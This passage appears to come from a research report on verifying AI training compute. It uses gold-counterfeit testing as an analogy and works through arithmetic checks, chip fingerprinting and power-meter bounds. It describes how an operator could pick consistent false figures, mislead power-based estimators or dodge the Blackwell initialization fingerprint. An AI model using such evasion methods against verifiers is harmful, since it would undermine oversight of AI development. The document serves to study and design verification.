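The two tests must also respond to the same part of the object. Density and surface composition are different properties, yet a tungsten coin with thick gold plating passes both tests, because weighing in water gives an average for the whole coin while X-ray fluorescence covers only the plating. If each test misses one fake in five, 4% of fakes pass both when the misses are unrelated, but 20% pass when the same thick layer of gold causes both misses. Either way, adding the second test can mean rejecting more genuine coins, since two tests that each reject 5% of them can together reject nearly 10%.

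The Safe House, which guarantees the metal it stores and bears the loss if it is wrong, checks at least three separate properties, or two plus X-rays. If a result looks slightly odd, it runs further tests, and it asks for an assay if those don't explain the result. The LBMA is more cautious and does not endorse any non-destructive method as definitive. Bar size may explain part of the disagreement, since the LBMA's standard bar weighs about 12.5 kg and is too thick for an eddy-current test.

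### One tester's experience

The best available account of how often forgers use tungsten comes from Zgorzynski, who tests about 35,000 coins a year. Eight years before writing the article, he had spoken at a Munich trade fair where dealers feared a flood of tungsten fakes, but it didn't come. He knew of seven heavily gilded Krugerrands, offered to a friend of his abroad, and three bars: one with tungsten rods inside, one with thin tungsten plates and one with a solid tungsten core.

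This is one expert's experience and does not give a rate. He did not test the Krugerrands, and people who pay for a test may own different coins from people who don't. His list would also omit any fake good enough to fool everyone.

Zgorzynski was more worried about gilded copper imitations of one-ounce bars from the Perth Mint in Australia. Forgers had improved them twice, down to the serial numbers on the plastic packs. Because copper is less dense than gold, the fakes are thicker than real bars, and he says two different tests would expose them immediately. Buyers still accepted them, including a branch of a German savings bank. Xetra-Gold describes what may be the same case, in which a savings bank bought bars without checking them, although the seller had bought them on eBay from a listing that clearly described them as dummies.

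The packaging can also interfere with the test. Zgorzynski reports that some forgers altered the film around a bar so that a conductivity reading taken through it came close to the value for real gold. Dealers like to measure through the plastic because opening a sealed pack destroys the certificate and lowers the resale price, but the reading then depends partly on material that came from the seller.

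Even genuine packaging can be too thick to test through. ITE's *Eddy Current Electrical Conductivity Meter* describes an instrument that corrects for a gap of up to 0.75 mm, but collectors often keep valuable coins in much thicker plastic cases, and Zgorzynski says no instrument gives a reliable reading through them. He once examined a counterfeit coin whose case, certificate and hologram were also fake. He also points out that forgers can buy the same instruments as testers and improve a fake until it passes.

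### Real gold with false marks

All these tests examine the metal, so they can miss fakes made of real gold. A collector's coin can sell for far more than its metal is worth, so a forger can profit by melting down scrap gold and striking a copy of a rare coin from it. Zgorzynski describes fakes of an old German 20-mark coin and says their conductivity is within the normal tolerance.

The same thing has happened with bars on a larger scale. *Fake-branded bars slip dirty gold into world markets* (Hobson, Reuters, 2019) reported that refiners and banks had found at least 1,000 one-kilogram bars of real gold, worth about $50 million, with forged Swiss refinery stamps. The industry makes 2 to 2.5 million one-kilogram bars a year, so the known fakes amounted to about 0.05% of one year's output, but the head of the refinery Valcambi believed that many more were in circulation. The forgers apparently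 wanted to sell smuggled or illegally mined gold, which reputable buyers would otherwise refuse or buy only at a discount. The head of the Perth Mint told Reuters that such bars "assay correctly, and they weigh correctly as well". Similarly, an AI chip can be genuine and still be in a country where export rules forbid it.

Some of the forgeries were slightly less pure than professional kilobars, which are normally 99.99% gold. When one refinery analysed three forgeries, two were 99.98% pure and one was 99.90%. A conductivity meter would struggle to detect the smaller difference. If the extra impurity were copper, 0.01% of it would lower the conductivity by about half a percent, judging by the figure for the ducat. Warming the bar by one or two degrees has roughly the same effect. Forgers with better refining equipment could also match the purity of genuine bars.

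The stamps were more revealing. Word of the forgeries spread in 2017 after JPMorgan found at least two bars in its vaults with the same identification number. According to people familiar with the decision, the bank then stopped buying gold in Asia unless it was newly made by one of a few refineries it trusted. ANZ, another bank, said its policy was to melt and recast the bars it bought before selling them. Melting a forged bar removes the false stamp and, with it, the evidence of forgery.

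### The bar database and surface fingerprints

In response, the LBMA proposed a global database in 2019 with a record of every kilobar. LBMA's *Gold Bar Integrity Initiative* (2021) set out what each record should contain, including the bar's serial number, brand, purity, production date and the date a refiner destroyed it. A vault could use these records to detect two bars with the same serial number, or a bar with the number of one that a refiner had already melted.

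The database that the LBMA launched in 2025 does not yet do this. According to LBMA's *Gold Bar Integrity Ecosystem*, all accredited refiners now use it to submit audit documents and the countries their gold comes from. London vaults are due to report their total holdings by December 2026, but a total does not reveal two bars with the same number. Since 30 April 2026, refiners have been able to report countries of origin during the year, and from 2027 they must do so every month, according to LBMA's *Gold Bar Integrity* (2026). On records of individual bars, LBMA's annual report (2025) says only that LBMA will examine their feasibility "beyond 2026".

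Surface fingerprinting is more developed. Every bar has tiny surface irregularities, which a refinery can photograph when it makes the bar. A later buyer takes another picture, and software compares the two. PAMP and Valcambi, two Swiss refiners, were already doing this in 2019. The Royal Canadian Mint has a similar system for its gold Maple Leaf coins. Participating dealers use a special reader to check a coin against the Mint's scans. The LBMA has accredited eight suppliers of security features, most of which use images of the surface, according to *The Silent Risk* by Moïse, who works for one of the suppliers.

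A fingerprint is much harder to copy than a stamp, and identity marks on chips follow the same idea. But a fingerprint helps only if somebody recorded it from the genuine bar, and LBMA's *Gold Bar Security Features* leaves the use of these features to the London vaults. The 2021 specification lets vaults add security features to older bars they already hold, but adding them to an undetected forgery would give the forgery a genuine record.

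A matching fingerprint shows which refinery made the bar, but buyers still have to rely on refiners' declarations and auditors' reports to judge where that refinery got the gold. Those checks can also fail. Claims Journal's *Gold Body Accused of Enabling Deaths at Tanzanian Gold Mine* (2026) reports an accusation that LBMA certification served as a "thick smokescreen" for serious abuses at a mine.

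## Arithmetic checks on declared training compute

A buyer who has only a seller's description of a gold bar can divide the stated weight by the stated volume. If the result is far from the density of gold, something in the description is wrong. A verifier can check a declared training run the same way, because the model size, amount of data, number of chips and dates must be consistent with one another. This is the easiest check on training compute, and it requires no instruments or site visit.

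### Two ways to count operations

The first way is to calculate operations from the model's parameters and the tokens it processes. Tokens are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, which predicts the next token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations per token. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) uses this count to estimate that running 19.2 million tokens through a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations.

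Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. For every matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to calculate the correction to the parameters. It therefore costs about 4 operations per parameter. *MoRE* (2026) has the same ratio, with three times as many operations in a model's expert layers during training as during inference. Adding the two passes gives

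training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many groups of parameters. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) explains that the formula for these models should include only the active parameters, those that process a given token.

The formula is approximate, partly because it omits operations that compare tokens with one another without using any parameters. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) lists fuller counts for four models. Compared with these, the formula is 19% too low for DeepSeek-V2, 11% too low for DeepSeek-V3, 10% too high for Qwen-72B and within 1% for Llama 405B.

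The second way starts from the chips:

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak rate × utilisation

Here the peak rate is in operations per second, and the first three terms give the maximum number of operations the chips could have performed. To check a declaration, a verifier divides the result of the first formula by this maximum. This gives the utilisation that the declaration implies, which the verifier can compare with the utilisation that real training runs achieve.

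### The European Commission's guidance

The European Commission (2025) accepts either calculation in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. The Commission allows this much error partly because some providers will estimate their compute before training ends. An honest provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 operations for a run that took 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold.

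All operations count equally, whatever number format the chip uses. Providers should include the computation that generates private synthetic training data, even for samples they throw away. They may leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger model whose outputs they use to teach a smaller one.

In its worked examples, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation, which is higher than many developers report. *EngGPT2* (2026) uses the chip-based method to classify a model under the AI Act. The main run took about 235,000 hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips at an average utilisation of 21%, which comes to 5.5 × 10^22 operations. With the Commission's assumptions for that chip, the same hours would give 1.3 × 10^23, or 2.3 times as much. Assuming utilisation instead of measuring it can cause an error far larger than 30%.

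### DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024, DeepSeek (2024) reported that its V3 model had 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, and that the main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens. The run took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about 54 days. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, but it has the same 16-bit peak of 989 × 10^12 operations per second. The calculation is:

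- from the model: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24
- maximum from the chips: (2.664 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) = 9.5 × 10^24
- implied utilisation: 3.3 / 9.5 = 35%

DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which in theory doubles the speed, and the run used only 17% of the 8-bit peak. The fuller count in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 and the 16-bit utilisation to 39%. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would imply a utilisation of over 600%, so the check would reveal the error.

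The low number of chip-hours surprised many people. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Meta had used 30.84 million, about 11 times as many, to train Llama 3.1 405B on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives the same 11-fold difference in operations, because Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. The implied utilisation is 33% for Llama, close to DeepSeek's 35%. DeepSeek's claimed reduction in chip-hours therefore came from the design of the model and did not require unusually efficient use of the chips.

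### Beam, a model from 2026

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) has enough detail for the same calculation. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters, and its main training run covered 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection AI used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days and gives each chip's 16-bit peak as 2,250 × 10^12 operations per second.

| Model | Operations (model formula) | Chip-hours | Implied share of 16-bit peak |
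|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.66 million (H800) | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6 × 10^25 | 30.8 million (H100) | 33% |
| Beam | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.23 million (GB300) | 13% |

Other figures in the report account for Beam's seemingly low 13%. Utilisation was 21% when training ran smoothly but averaged 18%, because the chips took time to regain speed after each restart. The run had to recover from 103 interruptions, and only 77% of the time, a share engineers call goodput, went into training steps that contributed to the final model. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) calculates the capacity a run uses up by dividing the counted operations by both utilisation and goodput. For Beam, the product of the two is 18% × 77%, or 13.9%. Excluding the 1.7 days when Reflection AI used the cluster for other purposes raises the implied utilisation to 13.9% as well.

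This agreement is some evidence that the figures are honest, because a liar would have to make each additional number consistent with the rest. But a verifier would need all of them. For example, multiplying the full 21.9 days by the headline utilisation of 21% gives 5.5 × 10^24 operations, 64% more than the count from the model.

### Which false claims would fail

Reported utilisation varies widely. According to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1. That is somewhat above the 33% calculated here, perhaps because the total hours include interruptions. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), average utilisation on H100s fell from 35.7% for models with one expert to 22.0% for models with 32. *Hugging Carbon* cites cases below 10%. For the main training run of a large language model, a verifier would have little reason to dispute any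 figure between about 10% and 50% of the 16-bit peak.

A declaration with too few chip-hours for the model would fail the check. If DeepSeek had declared one million hours for V3, the implied utilisation would have been 92%. If it had declared 45 trillion tokens and kept the 2.664 million hours, the implied utilisation would have been 105%, which is impossible in 16-bit arithmetic. The check is useful against a company that exaggerates how efficiently it trained a model.

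An operator trying to stay below a legal threshold would instead want to declare fewer operations than it performed. This lowers the implied utilisation, but honest developers often have low utilisation too. With V3's chip-hours, an operator that performed 3.3 × 10^24 operations could declare only 10^24. The implied utilisation would be 11%, which is still plausible, even though the operator had hidden more than two-thirds of the work.

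A verifier could narrow the range if it could predict the best utilisation a particular model should reach on a particular cluster, but Baker and colleagues list that as an open research problem.

### Operations and runs that the formula leaves out

A developer can honestly declare fewer operations than its chips executed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations for which the chips executed 1.5 × 10^25, because of recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers can discard some and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass once raises the total from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8, an increase of one-third, so the increase of one-half in the example would need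 some further overhead.

The Commission lets providers leave recomputation out, so the operator in this example would be declaring correctly. But a verifier who could measure the executed operations would find 5 × 10^24 more than declared, and the operator could attribute the whole difference to recomputation, truthfully or not. To judge that explanation, the verifier would have to know how the training software was set to handle recomputation. This setting can change between stages of a project. Reflection AI used no recomputation in Beam's main run and full recomputation in its later training on long texts. Crashes also add to the difference, because chips repeat any steps completed since the last saved copy of the model.

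Declared totals can also omit entire runs. DeepSeek stated that its figures excluded earlier research and small-scale experiments. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) leaves tests, discarded runs and retries out of its chip-hours. These exclusions can be large. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, reports about 34,000 chip-hours for the experiments in the paper and about 51,000 for the whole project, including preliminary work and failed jobs.

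For Beam, the largest omission from the calculation is a later stage of reinforcement learning, which Reflection AI describes openly. In this stage, the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. It ran for about four weeks on about 10,500 chips, using more than twice as much chip time as the main run. Reflection AI's table of utilisation figures does not cover it. If the chips averaged about 12% of their peak, this stage and the main run together would exceed 10^25 operations. The actual average may well have been lower, since around four-fifths of the chips were generating text, which is often limited by memory speed. The parameters-and-tokens formula for the main run does not reflect this uncertainty.

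### Figures invented together

An operator who knows the formulas can choose false figures that satisfy them. Suppose it trained a model of V3's size on 30 trillion tokens in 5.4 million chip-hours. It could declare 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours. The declared compute would be about half the true amount, but the implied utilisation would still be 35%.

If the developer publishes the model, outsiders can check one of the inputs by counting the parameters, but they cannot count the training tokens in the same way. Other checks need evidence beyond the operator's written declarations, such as the electricity the chips used or the result of rerunning part of the declared work.

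### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

After DeepSeek published its V3 report, critics questioned its account of a small developer with 2,048 chips and a $5.6 million training bill. According to heise online's *DeepSeek*, a German news report, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis made its own cost breakdown, and the published sum probably covered only a small part of the total. DeepSeek reportedly also had access to tens of thousands of accelerators, including H100s, which American rules barred from export to China.

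Arithmetic could not settle this dispute. The H100 and H800 have the same peak 16-bit throughput, so the implied utilisation is 35% whichever of them DeepSeek used. The calculation also cannot show whether the company had other chips. DeepSeek could have owned 50,000 accelerators and still have trained V3 on 2,048 of them, in which case both sides' figures would have been correct.

By 2026 the argument was about Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100, which also needs an American licence for export to China. In June, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported officials' concern that Chinese companies had obtained the chips through overseas subsidiaries. In July, the American government said that DeepSeek's competitor Moonshot AI had bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly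 used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, 2026). Officials and journalists made similar allegations about DeepSeek, but nobody published technical evidence.

The first such evidence came on 12 November, in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, from Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. The evidence is in the models' published parameters, which developers set to pseudo-random numbers before training. The exact pattern of these numbers depends partly on how many threads, or parallel streams of work, the chip uses to generate them, and traces of the pattern survive training. DePue searched for the starting settings and hardware that best reproduced these traces. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, while earlier models from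 the same companies matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. DePue confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

This is much better evidence than a consistent set of declared figures, but it concerns the chip that generated the starting numbers. Unemployment Labs writes that the evidence supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell chips also did the training. Some headlines went further, including Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* using banned chips. Owen (2026) notes in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the analysis ruled out an AMD chip for only one model. A match also doesn't show where the training took place, who owned the chips or whether anyone broke the law. A company that rented Blackwell chips abroad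 could leave the same traces as one that smuggled them into China.

The method may also work less well now that it is public. A developer could generate the starting numbers on a permitted chip and do all the training on Blackwell, at almost no extra cost. At equal utilisation, one Blackwell hour does the work of about 2.3 H800 hours, so the developer could also declare a run of 1.17 million Blackwell hours as 2.664 million H800 hours, with the same operation count and the same 35% utilisation.

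## Measuring the amount of computation from power draw

An operator can report false figures that are consistent with one another, but its chips still need electricity to run. A verifier can measure that electricity independently by putting its own meter on the supply cable. Of the proposed tests, this is the most similar to weighing gold in water, because energy is a property of the whole computation, just as density is a property of the whole bar. To calculate the number of operations from the reading, the verifier also needs to know the energy used per operation, which the meter does not measure.

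### The power equation

A chip computes by switching transistors. Each switch charges or discharges a tiny part of the circuit, and the energy this takes rises with the square of the supply voltage. A single multiplication involves many such switches, so every operation costs something. A chip also draws power when it does no arithmetic, because current leaks through its transistors and its memory needs constant refreshing. Adding the two gives

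power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use this equation in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* to work out how much a power meter can reveal about an operator trying to cheat. Their measurements are for Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020 that can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The energy of one operation is conveniently measured in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule, so a trillion operations per second at 1 pJ each draw 1 watt.

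*Energy Calculus* (2026) puts an idle A100's power draw at 40–60 W, compared with 300–400 W at full load. A chip at 10% utilisation therefore draws much more than 10% of its full power.

If the verifier knew the overhead and the energy per operation, it could rearrange the equation:

operations per second = (power − overhead) / energy per operation

Suppose the meter reads 300 W and 80 W of that is overhead. The remaining 220 W is enough for 200 trillion operations per second at 1.10 pJ per operation, but only 100 trillion at 2.19 pJ. Kimpson and colleagues measured both energies on one chip, for the same kind of multiplication in the same number format.

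Even so, power draw can help a verifier distinguish workloads that chip-hours would count as equal. *EnergAIzer* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) reports two matrix multiplications that took about the same time but drew 54 W and 150 W, because one of them left much of the chip idle.

### What changes the energy per operation

Baker and colleagues write that there is "no simple way" to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even with physical measurements. Kimpson and colleagues attribute the difficulty to four factors. They measured the effects of three by varying one at a time, and estimated the effect of the fourth, voltage, from general knowledge of chips.

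| Factor | Highest energy per operation divided by lowest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number format (32-bit to 8-bit) | 13.5 | Measured |
| Data values | 1.88 | Measured |
| Where the data sits in memory | 1.04 | Measured |
| Voltage | about 1.5 | Assumed |

The number format has the largest effect because a 32-bit multiplication involves far more circuitry than an 8-bit one.

Data values matter because a circuit uses energy mainly when its bits change. If a chip multiplies zeros over and over, few bits change. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, had already found that changing only the numbers in the matrices could vary an A100's power by up to 67%. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the chip also ran about 4% slower in the high-power case, so the energy per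 operation rose by about 74%, which is not far from the factor of 1.88. The same paper cites Gregersen and colleagues (2024), who found changes approaching 40% on an A100. Random numbers and numbers resembling real model data both used nearly as much energy as the most energy-intensive pattern that Kimpson and colleagues could devise. The lowest energy use came from artificial data such as zeros.

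The factor for memory is small only because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) assumes that an H100 uses 0.52 pJ for a 16-bit operation and 11.68 pJ to move one bit from its main memory, so fetching a single 16-bit number takes as much energy as 360 operations. A chip generating text for a single user fetches each parameter for just two operations, which brings the energy per operation to about 94 pJ, or 180 times that of the arithmetic alone. Real services reduce the energy per operation by handling many users at once, but the factor of 1.04 still should not be applied to declared inference. Kimpson and colleagues also expect the factor to be much larger for work limited by memory speed.

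A chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the voltage varies by about 10% in either direction, so its square varies by a factor of up to (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5. They could not test this because the cluster they used did not let them set the clock speed.

The three measured factors multiply to 26.5. Operations in the experiment used between 0.786 pJ and 19.5 pJ, a ratio of 24.8, so the factors combine roughly as expected. With the assumed voltage factor, the total range is about 40-fold. A verifier who knows the power draw but not which operations produced it is like a buyer who knows an alloy's density but not which metals are in it.

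Predicting power draw from a known calculation is much easier than working out the calculation from the power draw. Lee and colleagues predict the power of known AI calculations with an average error of about 8% on chips of the A100's generation and 7% on the H100. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) uses exact counts of operations and data transfers to predict energy use on Nvidia's newer B200 to within 0.69% on average. Two honest operators can still use different amounts of energy for the same calculation. In a standard program for one large multiplication, moving data took 17.9% of the energy. Liu and colleagues rewrote the program to move less data, which cut its total energy use by about 5.5%.

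### The hidden-compute bound

The verifier cannot calculate the exact number of operations, so Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much undeclared work could have run and still be consistent with the meter reading. They assume that the meter is perfect, that the operator cannot falsify its readings, and that the declared work really ran. The last assumption needs separate proof, such as by rerunning samples of the work.

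The hidden-compute bound, β, is the largest amount of undeclared computation that could go undetected, as a fraction of the most computation the machine could have done in the declared number format. Energy and time limit this amount.

Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The verifier knows only that each declared operation used between r_low and r_high, and that the overhead lies within a range of width ΔP. To avoid accusing an honest operator, it has to accept any reading up to the highest that the declared work could have caused. But the declared work may actually have used the least energy possible. The difference is power that could have gone into undeclared work:

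unexplained power = h × peak rate × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP

If an undeclared operation uses at least r_hidden, dividing by r_hidden and by the peak rate gives the energy limit:

energy limit = s·h + b

where s = (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden and b = ΔP / (r_hidden × peak rate).

The time limit is simpler. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the time, leaving at most 1 − h. If the undeclared work uses a number format that the chip processes γ times as fast, the most it can amount to is (1 − h)γ. Undeclared work has to satisfy both limits, so

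β = min[s·h + b, (1 − h)γ]

As h rises, the energy limit rises, because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy it should have used. The time limit falls, because there is less time left over. The worst case for the verifier is the point where the two are equal:

h = (γ − b) / (s + γ) and β = γ(s + b) / (s + γ)

### The result for the A100

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator declares 16-bit work and that the verifier has confirmed the format. In their tests, 16-bit operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ each, depending mostly on the data values.

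To find the least energy an undeclared operation could use, they ran a fixed amount of 16-bit work in a 10-second window, added increasing amounts of 8-bit work, and measured how much energy use rose per added operation. Each extra operation used 0.53 pJ, and they took the lower confidence limit of 0.51 pJ. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given a higher figure, because it would have included the energy the chip uses even when idle.

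The overhead ranged from 62.9 W on a cold chip to 96.2 W immediately after heavy work. Allowing 5% for the meter widens the range to 59.8–101.0 W, so ΔP is 41.2 W. The A100's peak rate for 8-bit operations is 624 trillion per second, twice its 16-bit rate, so γ is 2. The calculation is then:

- s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14
- b = 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 × 10^12 per second) = 0.26
- h = (2 − 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 0.42
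- β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 1.16

The same result can be expressed in watts. At 42% utilisation, the chip performs 131 trillion declared operations per second, which could take 144 to 288 W. With overhead, an honest operator's reading could be anywhere from 204 to 389 W. The gap of about 184 W is enough for 361 trillion undeclared operations per second at 0.51 pJ each, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak.

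β can exceed 1 because it compares 8-bit operations with the chip's 16-bit capacity. The declared work leaves 58% of the time free, and in that time the chip can perform 8-bit operations at twice the 16-bit rate, which gives 1.16.

A more accurate meter would barely change this, because the calculation already assumes a perfect meter, apart from the 5% allowance in the overhead. Longer observation averages out random noise but does not narrow the range of possible energies per operation. The variation among Hatchett's genuine gold coins posed the same problem.

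Meta reported utilisation of 38–43% for Llama 3.1, so an honest training run can have the value of h that leaves a verifier most uncertain. However, the formula overstates how much other work an operator could do, because it assumes that chips could run at full speed in all the time they normally spend waiting. Using the rates that Kimpson and colleagues' own programs reached, instead of the published peaks, lowers β to 0.91.

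The formula also combines the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive undeclared work, and perhaps no real run can have all three at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tested how much undeclared work an actual A100 could do without failing the energy check, and the highest figure they demonstrated was 0.41. For a verifier who knows only the energy used and the number format, the true worst case on this chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even the lower figure is a large share of the machine.

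### How more knowledge lowers the bound

Kimpson and colleagues then add further knowledge and restrictions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. The last column of the table roughly converts the figure for one chip to a year's work on 10,000 A100s, assuming that it applies to all of them.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Basis | Undeclared operations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used and number format | 1.16 | Measured energies, combined in the worst way | 1.1 × 10^26 |
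| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 | Assumed difference between machines; requires observing the clock | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Undeclared work is a realistic transformer | 0.071 | Measured energy; assumed type of work | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| The chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 | Measured overhead; assumed state of the chip | 5.8 × 10^24 |

The verifier could re-run the declared work on its own hardware to measure how much energy that work needs with its actual data. The range from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ would then shrink to the difference between the verifier's machine and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 pJ, with some support from measurements that agreed to within 2–3% on three more A100s. They did not compare different chip models or cooling systems. They suggest a difference of 0.2 pJ for chips from different manufacturers, which would make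 β about 0.54.

The 0.34 figure also depends on knowing the operator's clock speed, which the power meter does not show. If the operator can run the declared work at a different clock speed and voltage, the energy measured on the verifier's machine may be wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and β stays near 1. The chip could report its clock speed in a way the operator cannot falsify, the site could lock the clock, or an antenna near the rack might pick up the clock's frequency. According to Kimpson and colleagues, none of these methods is ready for use. The rows below 0.34 in the table also require the clock speed, so at present no verifier could obtain any of those three figures.

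The next reduction, to 0.071, assumes that an operator would want to hide only useful computation. The figure of 0.51 pJ is for multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues therefore took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, converted it to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text. The layer used at least 2.53 pJ per operation, so the same unexplained power would account for only a fifth as many operations. The correction is sensible, but they tested only two configurations of one layer, and other useful work may use less energy per operation. The assumption helps even without re-running the declared work. Using 2.53 pJ in the formula, with everything else as in the first row, gives a β of 0.40.

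They also consider an operator whose undeclared work must be in a 16-bit format, on the grounds that nobody could train a frontier model with 8-bit integers. This assumption lowers β from 1.16 to 0.66. The argument is reasonable for the A100 but weaker for newer chips, which also support 8-bit floating-point formats like the one DeepSeek used for V3.

The final step lowers β to 0.059 by excluding the overhead of a cold chip, because a chip working throughout the period cannot be cold. This narrows the overhead range from 41.2 W to 31.3 W. Uncertainty about overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining β. If a trusted instrument on site could measure the overhead directly, β would fall to 0.030.

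With every restriction in place, 10,000 A100s could still perform 5.8 × 10^24 undeclared operations in a year. That is below the European legal threshold but more than DeepSeek-V3's main training run took. With 100,000 chips, the total would be almost six times the threshold.

### Estimates from cooperative machines

Results are much more encouraging in experiments where nobody tries to deceive the verifier. One experiment used the power equation to estimate the number of operations in small training jobs on a Jetson Orin Nano, an Nvidia development board. The average error was 4.5% on jobs outside the calibration set.

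A larger version used two linked Nvidia V100s, from the generation before the A100, and 88 different training jobs. With power readings alone, the median error was 12.9%. Adding data on memory activity and traffic between the chips raised it to 15.1%. A small neural network lowered it to 10.4%. A typical error of that size is well within the 30% the European Commission allows in providers' own estimates.

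These jobs were easier to estimate because they had a lot in common. All the V100 jobs used 16-bit numbers and all the Jetson jobs used 32-bit numbers, so number format, the factor with the largest effect on energy, never varied within an experiment. Every job trained the same general type of model on random tokens and kept the chips busy at least 80% of the time. The estimators also relied on the machines' own sensors.

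When the V100 jobs were designed to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25% with the most effective deception, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. With an error of that size, a run of 1.36 × 10^25 operations would appear below the European threshold. The neural network was the most accurate method for ordinary jobs but the easiest to mislead. One person designed both the estimator and the attempts to defeat it, and excluded attempts that more than doubled the chip time, so a well-funded operator could probably mislead the estimator more.

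The results are consistent with those of Kimpson and colleagues. A verifier can estimate the number of operations fairly well when it knows roughly what the chips are doing, but an agreement between rivals also has to work when the operator misrepresents the workload.

### From one chip to a data centre

Kimpson and colleagues measured only one model of GPU, the A100, and read the energy from its built-in counter. Relying on the counter is reasonable in a laboratory where nobody is cheating, but a verifier would need an external meter. The counter's accuracy is also unclear. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites Nvidia's documentation for an error of 5% in power readings, but Kimpson and colleagues point out that this figure applies to much older chips and that Nvidia gives none for the A100's energy counter. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that the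 power sensors on the A100 and H100 sample only 25% of the running time. This probably had little effect on Kimpson and colleagues' energy measurements, because most came from repeating the same calculation for about 1.5 seconds.

The values of s, b and γ would differ on newer chips. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) gives figures that imply 46% more 16-bit operations per joule on an H800 than on an A100. Nvidia's B200 also supports 4-bit numbers, and *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured 7,700 trillion 4-bit operations per second on it, twice the 8-bit rate. The 8-bit rate is about twice the 16-bit rate, so γ could be 4 for declared 16-bit work. With s and b unchanged from the A100, that would raise β from 1.16 to 1.56.

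No one has yet extended the bound to a whole data centre. Kimpson and colleagues explain that an operator could choose how to divide declared work among many chips, and that each chip would have its own limits on energy and time. Baker and colleagues describe a related problem, in which the verifier can infer only a "menu of options" for what each server did from the readings. Suppose one server could have done 100 units of training or 200 of inference, and another 200 of training or 100 of inference. The operator could claim that the first did 100 units of training and the second 100 of inference, when the first had really done 200 of inference and the second 200 of training. The verifier could reject that claim as implausibly wasteful, since swapping the two jobs would have doubled the output of both.

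A few ordinary electricity meters can cover an entire site, but their readings include cooling, network equipment and other processors, which the verifier has to estimate and subtract. Measuring each chip separately avoids most of the error in those estimates, but Baker and colleagues warn that it may require redesigned servers, with a sensor between each of thousands of chips and its power supply. Inspectors would also have to check for hidden cables and unmetered generators, because electricity that bypasses the meter would not be counted.

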